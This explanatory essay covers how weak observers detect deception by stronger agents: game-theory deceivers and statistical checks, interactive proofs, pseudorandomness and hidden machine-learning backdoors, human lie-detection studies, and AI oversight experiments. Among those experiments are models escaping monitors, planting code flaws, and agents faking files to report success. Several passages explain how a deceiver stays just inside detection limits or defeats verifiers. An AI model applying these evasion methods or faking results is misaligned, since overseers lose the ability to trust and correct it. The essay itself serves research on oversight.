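
The pattern check tests whether the offers so far are typical of any sender on the list. If a sender's offers don't depend on what happened earlier, the receiver can just count them. A random sender should make each of the 11 offers about 9% of the time, and the receiver allows the real frequencies to differ from this by a set proportion. Short records need a wide tolerance. If every frequency had to be within half of its expected value, each offer would have to appear exactly once in 12 rounds, which is impossible because that would fill only 11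 of them. Alon and colleagues therefore let the tolerance change with the length of the record.

Counting doesn't work for threshold senders, because their offers depend on how the receiver responded earlier. Instead, the receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from each kind of sender and compresses them with gzip, a common file-compression program. Repetitive sequences shrink more, just as "0.1 twelve times" is shorter than a list of twelve different numbers. The receiver then compresses the real offers and checks whether they shrink by a normal amount for that kind of sender. A long run of identical low offers shrinks too much to look random.

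The reward check compares the receiver's total winnings with what it would have won in simulated games against the same kind of sender. Alon and colleagues show why this is useful with the example of a trickster who lowers a coin on a rod into a vending machine, collects a can of soda and pulls the coin back out. The machine could catch him by comparing the number of coins inside it with the number of cans it had released, without any information about the rod.

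A kind of sender stays on the list only while it passes both checks. The receiver never restores one it has crossed off, because it assumes senders don't change kind during a game. Once the list is empty, the receiver concludes it is facing something it can't model and rejects every offer for the rest of the game.

Both players lose when the receiver refuses: if six rounds remain and each offer is 0.1, refusing them all means the receiver gives up 0.6 and the sender gives up 5.4. But the deeper sender can simulate the receiver, including its checks, so it can predict what would set off the alarm and has a reason to make better offers before that happens. The receiver's predictability, which made it easy to deceive, also makes its threat credible, because the receiver is a program that will certainly carry the threat out. A person in its place might decide that 0.1 is better than nothing,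 and a deeper sender could predict that too.

### What the checks achieved

The compression test and the reward check each have a sensitivity setting. A setting of 0.1 accepts the middle 80% of simulated results, and 0.3 accepts only the middle 40%. Larger values are therefore stricter in the published algorithm, although the paper sometimes describes smaller values of the reward setting as stricter. Alon and colleagues tried five values of each setting, for a total of 25 combinations. They report 50 runs of each combination in the main text but 20 in a chart caption.

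With the pattern check at 0.1 and the reward check at 0.3, the ratio of the sender's winnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The deceiver still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers instead of making only low ones. With both checks at 0.3, the deceiver with the lower threshold set off the alarm after six rounds.

A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that the receiver earns more. Alon and colleagues compare what the receiver earns when playing deceivers with a benchmark of 0.1 per round, which they call the "sucker payoff".

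| Sender | Benchmark per round | Receiver's average with the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Truly random | 0.5 | About 0.4 at lenient settings, much less at strict ones |
| Deceiver with threshold 0.1 | 0.1 | Above 0.1 at most settings, about 0.2 at the best |
| Deceiver with threshold 0.5 | 0.1 | Below 0.1 unless both settings are 0.1 |

The deceiver with the higher threshold soon triggers the refusals, which leave both players with little. An earlier version of the paper, *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), calls the outcome "more equitable (if potentially less lucrative)".

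False alarms are the biggest weakness. The receiver wrongly broke off dealings with a truly random sender in fewer than half of the games at the most lenient settings, and in almost all of them at strict settings. This is largely because a random sender often fails a check by chance, and the receiver repeats the checks every round and breaks off permanently after one failure. Even at a setting of 0.1, a random sender will fall outside the middle 80% on about one check in five.

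An alarm is therefore weak evidence of deception. If every deceiver eventually sets it off, and so do 45% of random senders, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.45, or about 2.2. That raises a 10% probability of deception to only about 20%. At the strictest settings the ratio is close to 1, so an alarm is almost no evidence at all. No single combination of settings worked best against every sender. Alon and colleagues suggest that an oversensitive alarm might also help explain paranoia, which other researchers have attributed to imagining too many layers of thought in other people.

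The deceiver in these games knows exactly how the checks work. It simulates them and adjusts its offers to stay just inside the limits, until that is no longer profitable. The receiver never finds out what the deceiver really is, and Alon and colleagues accept that the checks encourage the deceiver to learn a better disguise. But to keep up the disguise, the deceiver has to pay the receiver more.

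A rough calculation shows how much a careful deceiver could take if it faced only the reward check and the receiver accepted every offer. Over 12 rounds, a random sender gives 6 units on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. At a setting of 0.1, the check accepts any total above about 4.6, so the deceiver could hold back 1.4 units, or 23%. Over 1,200 rounds, the average is 600 and the lowest acceptable total is about 586, so the deceiver could hold back only about 2%. A longer record reduces the share that a patient deceiver can take without detection, although the total amount still grows.

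### When the observer cannot see its losses

The reward check is useless if the observer can't see its rewards. Alon and colleagues test this situation in another 12-round game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. The computer picks one of two games at random. One player then chooses a row and the other a column, and neither sees any winnings until the end. The row player may know which game they are playing, but the column player never does. These are the row player's winnings, and the column player loses the same amount:

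| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the players are in Game 1. A shallow row player who knows this and expects the column player to choose at random prefers the top row, because its average payoff is 2, compared with 2/3 for the bottom row. A column player at depth 0 who sees the top row chosen repeatedly takes this as a sign that the game is Game 1 and chooses the middle column, where neither player gains anything.

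A row player at depth 1 exploits this by opening with the bottom row, as a shallow player would in Game 2. The column player then chooses the left column, which would be safe in Game 2 but loses 4 points in Game 1. Across the simulations, the average gap between the two players' rewards was 7 points.

A column player at depth 2 recognises the trick and chooses the right column, winning 2 each time the deceiver plays the bottom row. Now the deceiver can't understand its opponent's choices, and it attributes them to random noise. When Alon and colleagues give the deceiver the pattern check, it realises that no shallow opponent would play like this. It switches to the row whose worst outcome is least bad, which in Game 1 is the top row, the same row an honest player would have chosen. The column player then chooses the middle column, and both players get 0.

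The pattern check was enough here because a shallow column player's choices are highly predictable, so any departure stands out. In the ultimatum game, the deceiver could pass as a random sender, so it had much more room to vary its behaviour.

### When a profitable deception leaves a trace

A sender that behaved exactly like a random sender would earn the same as one, so it would gain nothing by the pretence. Alon and colleagues conclude that a deceiver must depart from typical behaviour at some point to profit. Their argument is persuasive for a game where everything the deceiver gains comes out of the receiver's winnings.

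Outside such games, a deceiver can profit without taking anything from the observer. Suppose a man on the run from the police rents a room under a false name and pays on time every month. His landlady gets what an honest tenant would have given her, so checking his payments won't reveal the deception. A deceiver may also take something the observer doesn't measure. A woman enjoying a conversation with a stranger may not notice that she has told him when her house will be empty.

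Even when a loss is measurable, the observer must know how honest players behave to recognise it. The receiver in the ultimatum game knows every kind of sender it would normally face and how each behaves. Alon and colleagues leave uncertainty about this to future work. An observer that is wrong about honest behaviour may mistake its own error for deception. Erratic behaviour, such as more random mistakes than usual, also makes it harder to tell what is normal.

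This is a serious problem when the other party is far more capable. The alarm shows only that the other party isn't on the observer's list, and an honest being with much deeper reasoning may not be on it either. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that a deeper player could set off the reward check by being unexpectedly generous. They suggest that the receiver could react only to losses, but then a being could deceive it by treating it well until the last moment. Their example is the witch in *Hansel and Gretel*, who feeds the children before she tries to eat them. A threat to refuse all future dealings also won't deter a deceiver that expects none.

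The evidence so far comes from simulations in which the deceiver reasons only one level deeper than its victim. Alon and colleagues expect the checks to work similarly against deceivers that reason more deeply, but they haven't tested this. A very capable deceiver might find a disguise that passes both checks and still benefit from the deception.

### Lies and the facts connected to them

An observer can also test what it is told against other facts. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* that lies are hard to keep up because every fact is connected to others. If someone tells a geologist that a pebble came from the beach at Half Moon Bay, the geologist may see at once that it is the wrong kind of rock or isn't worn enough to have come from a beach. A liar who isn't a geologist wouldn't know which details could expose the lie.

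Protecting one lie often takes several more, and each one is something else to check. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a man claims he was on a business trip. When asked what it was about, he says he was in confidential negotiations with a major client. The other person is pleased for him and wants to ring his boss to say thank you, so he has to add that the boss is out of the office.

How well questioning exposes a liar depends on how much he has overlooked. If he has prepared for 95% of the questions someone might ask, 20 independent questions have a 64% chance of finding a gap. That chance falls to 2% if he has prepared for 99.9% of them. The person asking must also be able to recognise a wrong answer. A more capable deceiver can therefore benefit both from preparing better and from facing an observer who knows less about the subject.

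Yudkowsky doesn't claim that every lie is discovered, because some connections between facts are far too weak to use. For example, a penny on Earth exerts a tiny pull on the Moon, but working out from the Moon whether it had landed heads or tails would be impractically hard. One reader commented that people often don't bother to check even obvious lies. Another imagined an AI system lying about whether it had acquired a goal that would eventually destroy humanity, and couldn't see how anyone would catch the lie until the system started to pursue that goal. Unlike many facts about the past, a secret intention may leave very few traces until the deceiver acts on it.

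### A deceiver that controls every channel

*Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* exempts God from the argument, with the invented proverb "Only God can tell a truly plausible lie." One reader asked whether a being with godlike powers could change the laws of physics so that an identical pebble formed in completely different circumstances. Such a being would control every answer the observer got, so asking more questions would help only if it made a mistake.

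The checks in the ultimatum game fail for a similar reason. Suppose a fund manager has emptied a client's account, and her only record of her savings is the statements he sends her. She compares them with what an honest manager would have earned, and both the pattern of returns and the total match because he writes the statements that way. She may find out when she tries to withdraw the money and spend it. But the perfect deceiver, which also controls her senses and memory, could fake the withdrawal or make her forget that it had failed.

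Threatening to refuse further dealings doesn't help against such a being either, unless it wants something the observer can withhold. The fund manager needs his client to keep her savings with him. A being that runs her whole world may not need her cooperation, or may be able to make her believe she refused when she didn't.

Most deceivers control much less than this, and a single record they can't alter may be enough to expose them. But the observer has to know which record that is, and a deceiver has good reason to supply a false one. If the client calls the fund's auditor at the number printed on her statement, she may reach a friend the manager has arranged to answer.

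## Which claims can a weak observer check without trusting the speaker?

An observer can check some claims with its own arithmetic, without any outside record. A stranger who says that 8,051 is 83 × 97 may have needed a while to find those factors, but the observer can check them with one multiplication, and the result doesn't depend on who the stranger is or what he wants.

The gap in difficulty between finding a number's factors and checking them widens as the number gets longer. Multiplying numbers with twice as many digits takes about four times as many steps by the school method. The work of factoring grows so much faster that much of the encryption on the Internet has relied on the difference, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. His 2007 blog post *The Aaronson $25.00 Prize* gives the example of a quantum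 computer that produces the factors of a 5,000-digit number. Someone who had never heard of quantum mechanics could still check those factors by multiplying them.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, even if they are hard to find, such as large Sudoku puzzles. Nobody has proved that any of these problems are harder to solve than to check, but nearly all specialists assume so. Aaronson suggests that if they were wrong, it would be as though anyone able to appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. In that case, a more capable being would have much less to teach us about such problems, because we could quickly find the solutions ourselves.

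A completed Sudoku grid proves that the puzzle has a solution. Proving that a huge puzzle has no solution is much harder, because the obvious proof would list every possible grid and show what is wrong with each one. An observer with limited time could never read it, but can check many claims like this by asking the speaker questions.

### Questioning a prover

In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true. Babai, and separately Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, introduced the idea in 1985, according to *Relativistic quantum cryptography* (2015). The prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier can make random choices but must finish in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length n (for example, n² but not 2ⁿ).

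A good protocol is both complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability. Soundness means that no prover, however powerful, can convince the verifier of a false claim except with low probability. The MIT lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) set the first probability at 2/3 or more and the second at 1/3 or less, but the exact figures hardly matter because repeating the protocol makes errors as rare as the verifier likes.

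The standard example involves graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Suppose a being shows you two charts of friendships, each with 10,000 unnamed people, and claims that they are different networks. If they were the same network drawn twice, the being could prove it by listing which person in one chart matches which person in the other. A computer could easily check the list by going through about 50 million pairs of people. But proving by brute force that the networks are different would require ruling out every possible matching, and the number of matchings has more than 35,000 digits.

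You can test the claim like this instead:

1. Secretly flip a coin to choose one of the two charts.
2. Shuffle the people in it at random and redraw it.
3. Show the being the new drawing and ask which chart you started with.
4. Compare its answer with the coin.

If the networks are different, the drawing matches only one of the charts. A being with unlimited computing power can work out which, so it always answers correctly. If the networks are the same, any drawing is equally likely to have come from either chart, so it contains no information about your coin flip and the being can only guess.

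A lying prover therefore survives each round with probability 1/2. *Is Quantum Mechanics Falsifiable?* (2012) gives the chance of surviving k independent rounds as at most 1/2ᵏ, or 1 in 1,048,576 for 20 rounds.

Twenty correct answers are about a million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who began 99.9% sure that the claim was false would end up with only about 0.1% doubt that it was true. No amount of evidence could move anyone in the case of the perfect demon, but here it can, because the observer chooses the questions and the being controls only the answers.

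One wrong answer shows that the being is dishonest, less capable than the test assumes, or both. It doesn't show that the two charts are the same, because a being that can't tell them apart may still be right that they differ.

You also can't use the test to convince anyone else. The being only tells you which chart you chose, which you already knew, so you could have written a record of 20 correct answers without its help. *Relativistic quantum cryptography* describes an interactive proof as something you can explain in class but can't publish in a book. If a hidden being convinced one person in this way, everyone else would have to trust that person or run the test themselves.

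### Catching a lie about a very long sum

The graph test works for one kind of problem, while the sum-check protocol covers many more, including claims that a set of conditions has no solution.

Suppose there are 100 switches and 400 conditions, such as "at least one of switches x, y and z is on". A being claims that no setting of the switches satisfies all the conditions. There are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, more than 10³⁰, which is too many for the observer to try.

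The protocol turns this claim into arithmetic. In *PHYS771 Lecture 16*, Aaronson writes 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", so that the condition becomes

1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z),

which equals 1 if at least one of the switches is on and 0 if none is. Multiplying all 400 expressions together gives 1 for a setting that satisfies every condition and 0 for any other. Adding up this product over all the settings therefore counts the solutions, and the being's claim is that the sum is 0.

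The product is a polynomial, an expression built by adding and multiplying, so the verifier can also put in numbers other than 0 and 1. Asking about position 40 helps to expose a lie, even though a switch can't be in that position.

For example, if x and y can each be 0 or 1, the values of x + y over the four possible settings add up to 0 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The prover and verifier keep only the remainder after dividing by 101, so that the verifier can choose at random from a limited set of numbers. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the sum is 5.

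1. The verifier asks for a formula that adds up the cases for y but leaves x open. The true formula is 2x + 1, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 4, which would expose the lie. The prover sends x + 2 instead, which gives 2 + 3 = 5.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 40. The prover's formula gives 42, whereas the true one gives 81. The prover now has to defend 42.
3. The verifier asks for a formula with x fixed at 40 and y left open. The true one is 40 + y, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 81. The prover sends 2y + 20, which gives 20 + 22 = 42.
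4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7. The prover's formula gives 34. The verifier works out x + y for itself, gets 47, and rejects the claim.

The prover would have escaped if the verifier had picked 1 for x, where x + 2 and 2x + 1 are equal, or 20 for y, where 2y + 20 and 40 + y are equal. Two different straight lines cross at most once. More generally, two different polynomials of degree d (the highest power they contain) agree in at most d places. If there are N numbers to choose from, the prover has at most a d/N chance of escaping in each round. Over n rounds, one for each variable, the chance is at most

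nd/N.

In the example this is 2/101, or about 2%. With 100 switches and 400 conditions, d is at most 1,200. If N is a prime with 128 binary digits, a liar's chance is less than 1 in 10³³, and the verifier needs only 100 rounds.

Aaronson compares the lying prover to the girl in *Rumpelstiltskin*, "trapped in bigger and bigger lies". A man who invents a business trip also has to keep adding lies, but he might prepare answers to 99.9% of the questions he is likely to face. The prover can't, because any false formula it sends is wrong at nearly every number the verifier might pick.

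People already use these ideas to check computers they don't trust. MIT presents sum-check as a way to check work done on your data by someone else's machine, and *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) traces its development into modern systems that produce very short proofs of long computations.

### What an all-powerful prover could show us

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan discovered how to prove claims like the one about the switches, and about a month later Adi Shamir extended their result. He showed that the problems with interactive proofs (IP) are exactly those a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory (PSPACE), even if it needed an enormous amount of time. Computer scientists write this as IP = PSPACE.

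Chess is a good example. Suppose a super-intelligent alien claims that White can always win with perfect play. It could play us and beat us, but Aaronson points out that we would then know only that it was a better player. An interactive proof could establish the claim itself. The theorem covers chess on a board of any size n × n, as long as the limit on the number of moves grows no faster than some fixed power of n. (Without a limit, the problem is harder, and the alien would need a second prover.)

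Aaronson (2008), in *Quantum Complexity Theory Lecture 17*, explains that the protocol transforms chess into a different game, about polynomials, in which one side's best strategy is to move at random. The verifier plays that side, so it needs no skill. If the alien beats random moves in the new game, it could have beaten any opponent. The theorem describes how the verifier's work grows with the size of the board, so we can't use it to work out how long the proof would take for ordinary chess.

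A being can also know an answer without being able to prove it to us. In Shamir's protocol, the prover may need exponentially more time than it took to find the answer. When Aaronson offered his $25 prize in 2007, nobody knew whether a quantum computer could convince a sceptical ordinary computer of every answer it could find, although an all-powerful prover could have. If a less powerful being offered no proof, that would be weak evidence that it was lying.

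### Questioning two provers separately

Detectives put suspects in separate cells so that they can't match their stories. A verifier can do the same with two provers, who may agree on a plan beforehand but can't communicate once the questions begin.

*MIP*=RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that can be applied to a chart of who has quarrelled with whom. Suppose everyone on the chart has quarrelled with the same number of people. The provers claim to have divided everyone into two teams so that at least 90% of quarrelling pairs are on opposite teams. The verifier knows that either this is possible or no division separates more than 60% of the pairs. It picks a quarrelling pair at random, say Ann and Bill. For each prover, it flips a separate coin to choose Ann or Bill, then asks which team that person is on. The provers' answers should match if they were asked about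 the same person and differ if they were asked about different people.

Honest provers pass at least 95% of the time, because they always pass when the verifier asks about the same person and at least 90% of the time otherwise. If no good division exists, no plan passes more than 90% of the time. Over 1,000 rounds, that is about 950 passes compared with 900, a difference that chance would rarely produce. If the provers could talk to each other, they could find out whether they had received the same question and pass every time, whatever the chart looked like.

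The verifier needs to check only one quarrel per round, so it can test charts far too large to read. The general result, MIP = NEXP, is that separated provers can convince a limited verifier of claims whose ordinary written proofs would be exponentially long.

Ji and colleagues went further by allowing the provers to share quantum entanglement, which correlates their measurements without letting them send messages. They proved that such provers can convince a limited verifier that a computer program will eventually stop, however long it runs, although no algorithm can decide this for every program (MIP* = RE). But entanglement can also help provers cheat, and Aaronson mentions protocols that are sound only if the separated provers don't share it.

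### Who could cheat?

Unlimited computing power alone wouldn't let a deceiver get a false claim past any of these tests, but other powers would. The table shows which ones.

| Power of the deceiver | Checking factors | Graph test | Sum-check | Two provers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing | No | No | No | No |
| Reading the verifier's mind | No | Yes | No, if the verifier picks each number late enough | Yes |
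| Foreseeing random choices | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Corrupting the verifier's reasoning or memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the graph test, the verifier has to keep its coin flip secret until the prover has answered. Aaronson notes that a prover able to "peer into Arthur's study" (Arthur is the verifier) would get every answer right even if the graphs were the same. Sum-check doesn't need this secrecy. The verifier announces each random number anyway, so a prover that can read the verifier's mind gains nothing, as long as the verifier chooses the number after receiving the prover's formula.

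A prover that could foresee the verifier's number would still defeat sum-check. In the example above, suppose it knew the verifier would pick 40 for x. It could send 25x + 91 instead of x + 2. With remainders after division by 101, the values of this formula at 0 and 1 also add up to 5, but at 40 it gives 81, the true value. The prover could then answer every remaining question honestly and pass.

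When computer scientists call a prover omniscient, they mean that it can compute anything but doesn't know what the verifier will ask next. An all-knowing God in the classical sense would also know the questions in advance, and so could pass these tests with false claims. Passing would therefore be good evidence only for someone who already trusted God not to cheat.

Simulators who could restart our world from any moment might not need foresight to pass the graph test. They could let a prover guess and restart the round after each wrong guess. Getting 20 correct answers in a row would take about 40 attempts on average, and we would remember only the successful rounds.

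Even a small suspicion of cheating limits what the graph test can show. Suppose the person who began 99.9% sure that the claim was false also thinks there is a 1% chance that the being can see her coin and would use this to lie. Then 20 correct answers have a probability of at least 1% even if the charts are the same, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 100. She would still be about 91% sure that the claim was false, and more rounds wouldn't help. She would have to make her coin harder to see.

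The two-prover test has a similar weakness, because the verifier must know that the provers can't communicate. A detective can check the walls between two suspects' cells, but someone who hears two voices from a hidden world can't easily tell whether they belong to two beings or one.

Descartes' demon defeats even the check on the factors, because it can corrupt the verifier's arithmetic and memory. A low error rate does not protect against such corruption.

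Aaronson asks whether proofs that depend on such assumptions are something new in philosophy. Mathematicians have traditionally thought of a proof as either an explanation that makes them certain or a series of formal steps from axioms. He adds a third kind, any process that can end in a particular way only if the claim is true. He attributes one response to the physicist David Deutsch, that every proof is a physical process in a brain or computer, so even traditional proofs depend on beliefs about physics. This seems right, but someone checking a proof in a book has to trust only her own faculties and the book's axioms, while the verifier in an interactive proof also has to know something about the prover's limits, which is difficult if the prover is a hidden being.

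### Claims that calculation can't settle

In all these tests, the verifier has or can look up everything the claim is about, such as two charts or the rules of chess. It doesn't have that access for most of what a hidden being might tell us.

Suppose a creator says it has never interfered with our world. Imagine a list with an entry for every event in history, marked 1 if the creator interfered and 0 if it didn't. Even if we could look up individual entries, the creator could only point to one 0 after another to support this claim. If the list had a billion entries and only one was a 1, looking up 1,000 at random would give us a one in a million chance of finding it.

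Fortnow and Sipser proved that asking questions doesn't solve this problem. They considered a prover trying to convince a verifier that an exponentially long list contains only zeroes. If someone secretly changed one random entry to a 1, a conversation that had convinced the verifier would almost certainly go exactly as before, as Aaronson explains. Sum-check avoids the difficulty because a formula known to the verifier generates all the entries, but nobody has a formula that generates every event in history.

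A proof can still help if the observer trusts some observations. Suppose a being says that a certain comet passed close to the Earth in the year 900. The being could prove that this follows from the equations of motion and the comet's present position and speed. We would still need to trust our measurements and assume that nothing had disturbed the comet since. The fund manager who invents his client's statements could likewise prove that he had added up ten million transactions correctly, but the client would need a trustworthy list from the stock exchange to find out whether the transactions took place.

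We can learn little about a being's intentions by checking its proofs. It could give us a thousand sound proofs either to help us or to make us believe a false claim it planned to make next.

These tests also do not establish who the prover is. *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (2007) includes the graph test in its discussion of how we could recognise a machine with powers beyond those of any ordinary computer. A being that passes the test shows that it can tell the two graphs apart. This may not be very impressive, because ordinary computers can solve the problem extremely easily in practice, as Aaronson notes. Passing a harder test would show a greater ability, but another being might have it too.

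### When a difference is too hard to find

A limited observer may also be unable to tell apart two very different things. Computer scientists call this computational indistinguishability, and pseudorandom numbers are the simplest example.

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer one. The long string isn't truly random, but no efficient test can reliably distinguish it from one that is. More exactly, any efficient test flags a string from the generator with almost the same probability as a truly random one, and the difference must shrink faster than one divided by any fixed power of the seed's length. If a test flags half of all truly random strings, for example, it flags almost exactly half of the pseudorandom ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

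Suppose the seed has 100 binary digits and the output has a million. The generator can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ different outputs, a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. An observer with unlimited computing power could try every seed and check whether any produced the string it was given. A truly random string would almost never match. But an observer trying a billion seeds a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

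This kind of deception leaves a difference that an observer with more computing power would notice, whereas a perfect demon would leave none. The deception requires only a problem that the observer can't solve in time, not control of the observer's senses or memory.

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. A proof would show that some problems in NP are harder to solve than to check. But Aaronson says there are many plausible candidates, and that modern cryptography depends on at least some of them working.

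If they do work, a deceiver could use one to defeat the graph test without reading anyone's mind. Suppose the verifier has no coin and gets its random choices from a device that the prover secretly supplied. The choices pass every randomness test the verifier can run, including the gzip check from the ultimatum game. But the prover knows the seed, so it knows every choice in advance.

Under similar assumptions, cryptographers have proved that someone can hide behaviour in certain kinds of trained machine-learning model so that no efficient inspection will find it.

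## How well do weaker observers detect deception in experiments?

Experiments in which ordinary people judge one another provide a baseline, because neither side is much more capable than the other. In *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths in real time without training or special aids. The judges were right 54% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

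The judges recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, so they mistook 39% of the truths for lies. They were therefore about 1.2 times as likely to accuse a liar as a truth-teller (a likelihood ratio of 47/39). An accusation from such a judge should raise a 10% suspicion of lying to only about 12%. Honest people also looked more deceptive when they badly wanted the judge to believe them.

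Nobody seems to be especially good at detecting lies. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo found that the best individual scores, about 75%, were no higher than would be expected if that many judges had all guessed. For example, if each judge hears 20 statements, about 2% of those who guess will get 15 or more right. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

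*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) gives two possible reasons people fail to detect lies. They may rely on the wrong signs, or liars may give off too few usable signs. For body language, there is good evidence for the second explanation. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (2020) concludes that decades of research have not found a single reliable non-verbal sign of lying, and that the popular theory that fleeting facial expressions reveal lies has no scientific support.

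What people say may be more useful. In the nine experiments in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere and colleagues, 2023), participants who could use any sign they liked performed at chance, but those told to consider only how detailed a statement was could consistently tell lies from truths. The improvement was modest. *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* reports that in two of the experiments, people using only detail were right 59% and 66% of the time, compared with 54% and 59% for people using several signs. The data from the first of these two experiments were only about 2.5 times as likely if the method helps as if it doesn't.

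Telling observers to look for detail can also backfire. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, observers detected a lying interviewee 43% of the time without this instruction and 23% of the time with it. The instruction made them find the interviewee more believable. *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* accepts that detail is the most informative verbal sign but calls it unsuitable for catching liars, partly because a border guard has no time to transcribe an interview and count the details.

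Observers may do better if they can ask questions. *A cognitive approach to lie detection* combines studies in which interviewers made lying mentally harder, encouraged people to say more, or asked unexpected questions. Accuracy was 71%, compared with 56% in standard interviews. Critics who re-analysed the data found a much smaller advantage, because accuracy in the standard interviews was unusually low and the strongest results came from the least reliable data.

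Observers can also fail to detect lies when they are far more capable than the deceiver. Adults know far more than children and reason better, but even professionals are generally no better than chance at detecting children's lies, as are adults overall, according to Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance*, a summary of a 2017 meta-analysis. Greater capability helps only if there is something to notice and the observer knows what it means.

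### Rating deceivers and overseers

Researchers can study large gaps in capability by pairing weak AI models with strong ones, which is easier than creating such gaps between people. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) did this with games in which one model, the Houdini, tries to get away with something and another, the Guard, tries to stop it.

They rated both sides with Elo scores, which come from chess. If the Houdini's score is H and the Guard's is G, the Guard's chance of winning is

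1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard wins 50% of the time when the scores are equal, about 24% when it is rated 200 points lower, and about 9% when it is rated 400 points lower.

Each model has separate scores for playing as a Guard and as a Houdini in each game, and a general score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. Engels and colleagues looked at how skill at a game changes with general ability. They expected skill to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line, and flatten again once there was nothing left to learn. The results roughly followed this pattern in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. Once two players have both reached the upper flat part, even a far more capable one has no advantage, just as a genius can't beat a competent player at noughts and crosses.

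They used four games to represent oversight:

| Game | What the Houdini does | What the Guard does | Estimated Guard success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers and eliminates them one by one | Plays the villagers, who discuss and vote on whom to eliminate | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argues one side of a question | Reads the debate and picks the correct side | 51.7% |
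| Backdoor Code | Adds a hidden flaw to a working program | Inspects the program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Plays an AI system trying to escape from a company | Plays the monitor trying to stop it | 9.4% |

These percentages come from the fitted lines, not from games played at that gap. They also assume that the Guard has help from models between its own level and the Houdini's. A trusted model first oversees one slightly stronger than itself. If this works, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next one, until the chain reaches the Houdini. Every step has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each step.

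Suppose that at some game, a Houdini with the same general ability as the Guard would be rated 200 points below it, and that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill on either side. A Houdini with a 500-point general advantage would then be rated 300 points above the Guard, and the Guard would win about 15% of the time. If an intermediate model split the gap into two steps of 250 points, each Guard would face a Houdini rated only 50 points higher and win about 43% of the time, so both Guards would win about 18% of the time. With three steps, the chance that every Guard wins would fall to about 16%. Intermediate helpers therefore improve the odds only slightly in this case, and only if a model that has passed one check can be trusted to carry out the next.

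### What the four games measured

The result for Debate, which looks the best, isn't directly comparable to the others. A judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time, while a Guard playing at random in the other games would almost never win.

In two 2024 studies, one by Khan and colleagues and one by Kenton and colleagues, AI models debated in front of weaker judges. Engels and colleagues describe both studies as finding that interaction with a stronger model can improve a judge's accuracy, but say they compared only a few models. Their own experiment used a wider range. Two debaters took opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge couldn't see the source text that would have settled the question. More capable judges did better on three of the four sets of questions, while more capable debaters gained little on the main one, partly because each debater faces an opponent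 who can expose its errors. The judge would lose that protection if the debaters agreed to deceive it together, as the separated provers in an interactive proof could do if they were able to talk to each other.

In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often because they were more likely to write a flaw that worked. They were no more likely to get a working flaw past the Guard. Even the strongest Houdinis didn't win much more than half their games against the weakest Guards, so the 10% estimate depends on extending the fitted lines. Some of the Houdini's advantage in that estimate also comes from programming skill.

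The low figure for Wargames is also hard to attribute to the capability gap. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated five months of events and decided whether the AI system had escaped. Greater capability helped the Guard but barely helped the Houdini, so the Guard's poor chances probably have more to do with rules that favour escape. The narrator also tended to repeat details, with a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma appearing as the AI system's target in 12% of the transcripts.

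Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are much simpler than real oversight. The hidden flaws only had to pass automated tests and were often obvious to people, and describing an escape is very different from carrying one out. The researchers also told the models to deceive, so the games provide little evidence of how a model would deceive for reasons of its own. In Mafia, the game closest to ordinary lie detection, general ability helped the villagers more than it helped the player hiding among them.

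### Breaking a judgement into small questions

A weak judge may do better if it doesn't have to decide all at once whether someone is honest. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FORMALJUDGE* with AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools. Some tasks, in areas such as medicine, law and finance, gave agents a chance to fake a result instead of admitting failure. For example, an agent might create a false file and report that it had found the one it needed.

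The agents were four Qwen-2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). The same four models served as judges, which gave 16 pairings. For each size of agent, the judges assessed 200 deceptive and 200 honest records. When they used various forms of ordinary reasoning, their accuracy was 78–85% for the smallest agent but only 62–71% for the largest. With FormalJudge, it stayed between 91% and 96%. Even the 7-billion-parameter judge was more than 90% accurate on the 72-billion-parameter agent.

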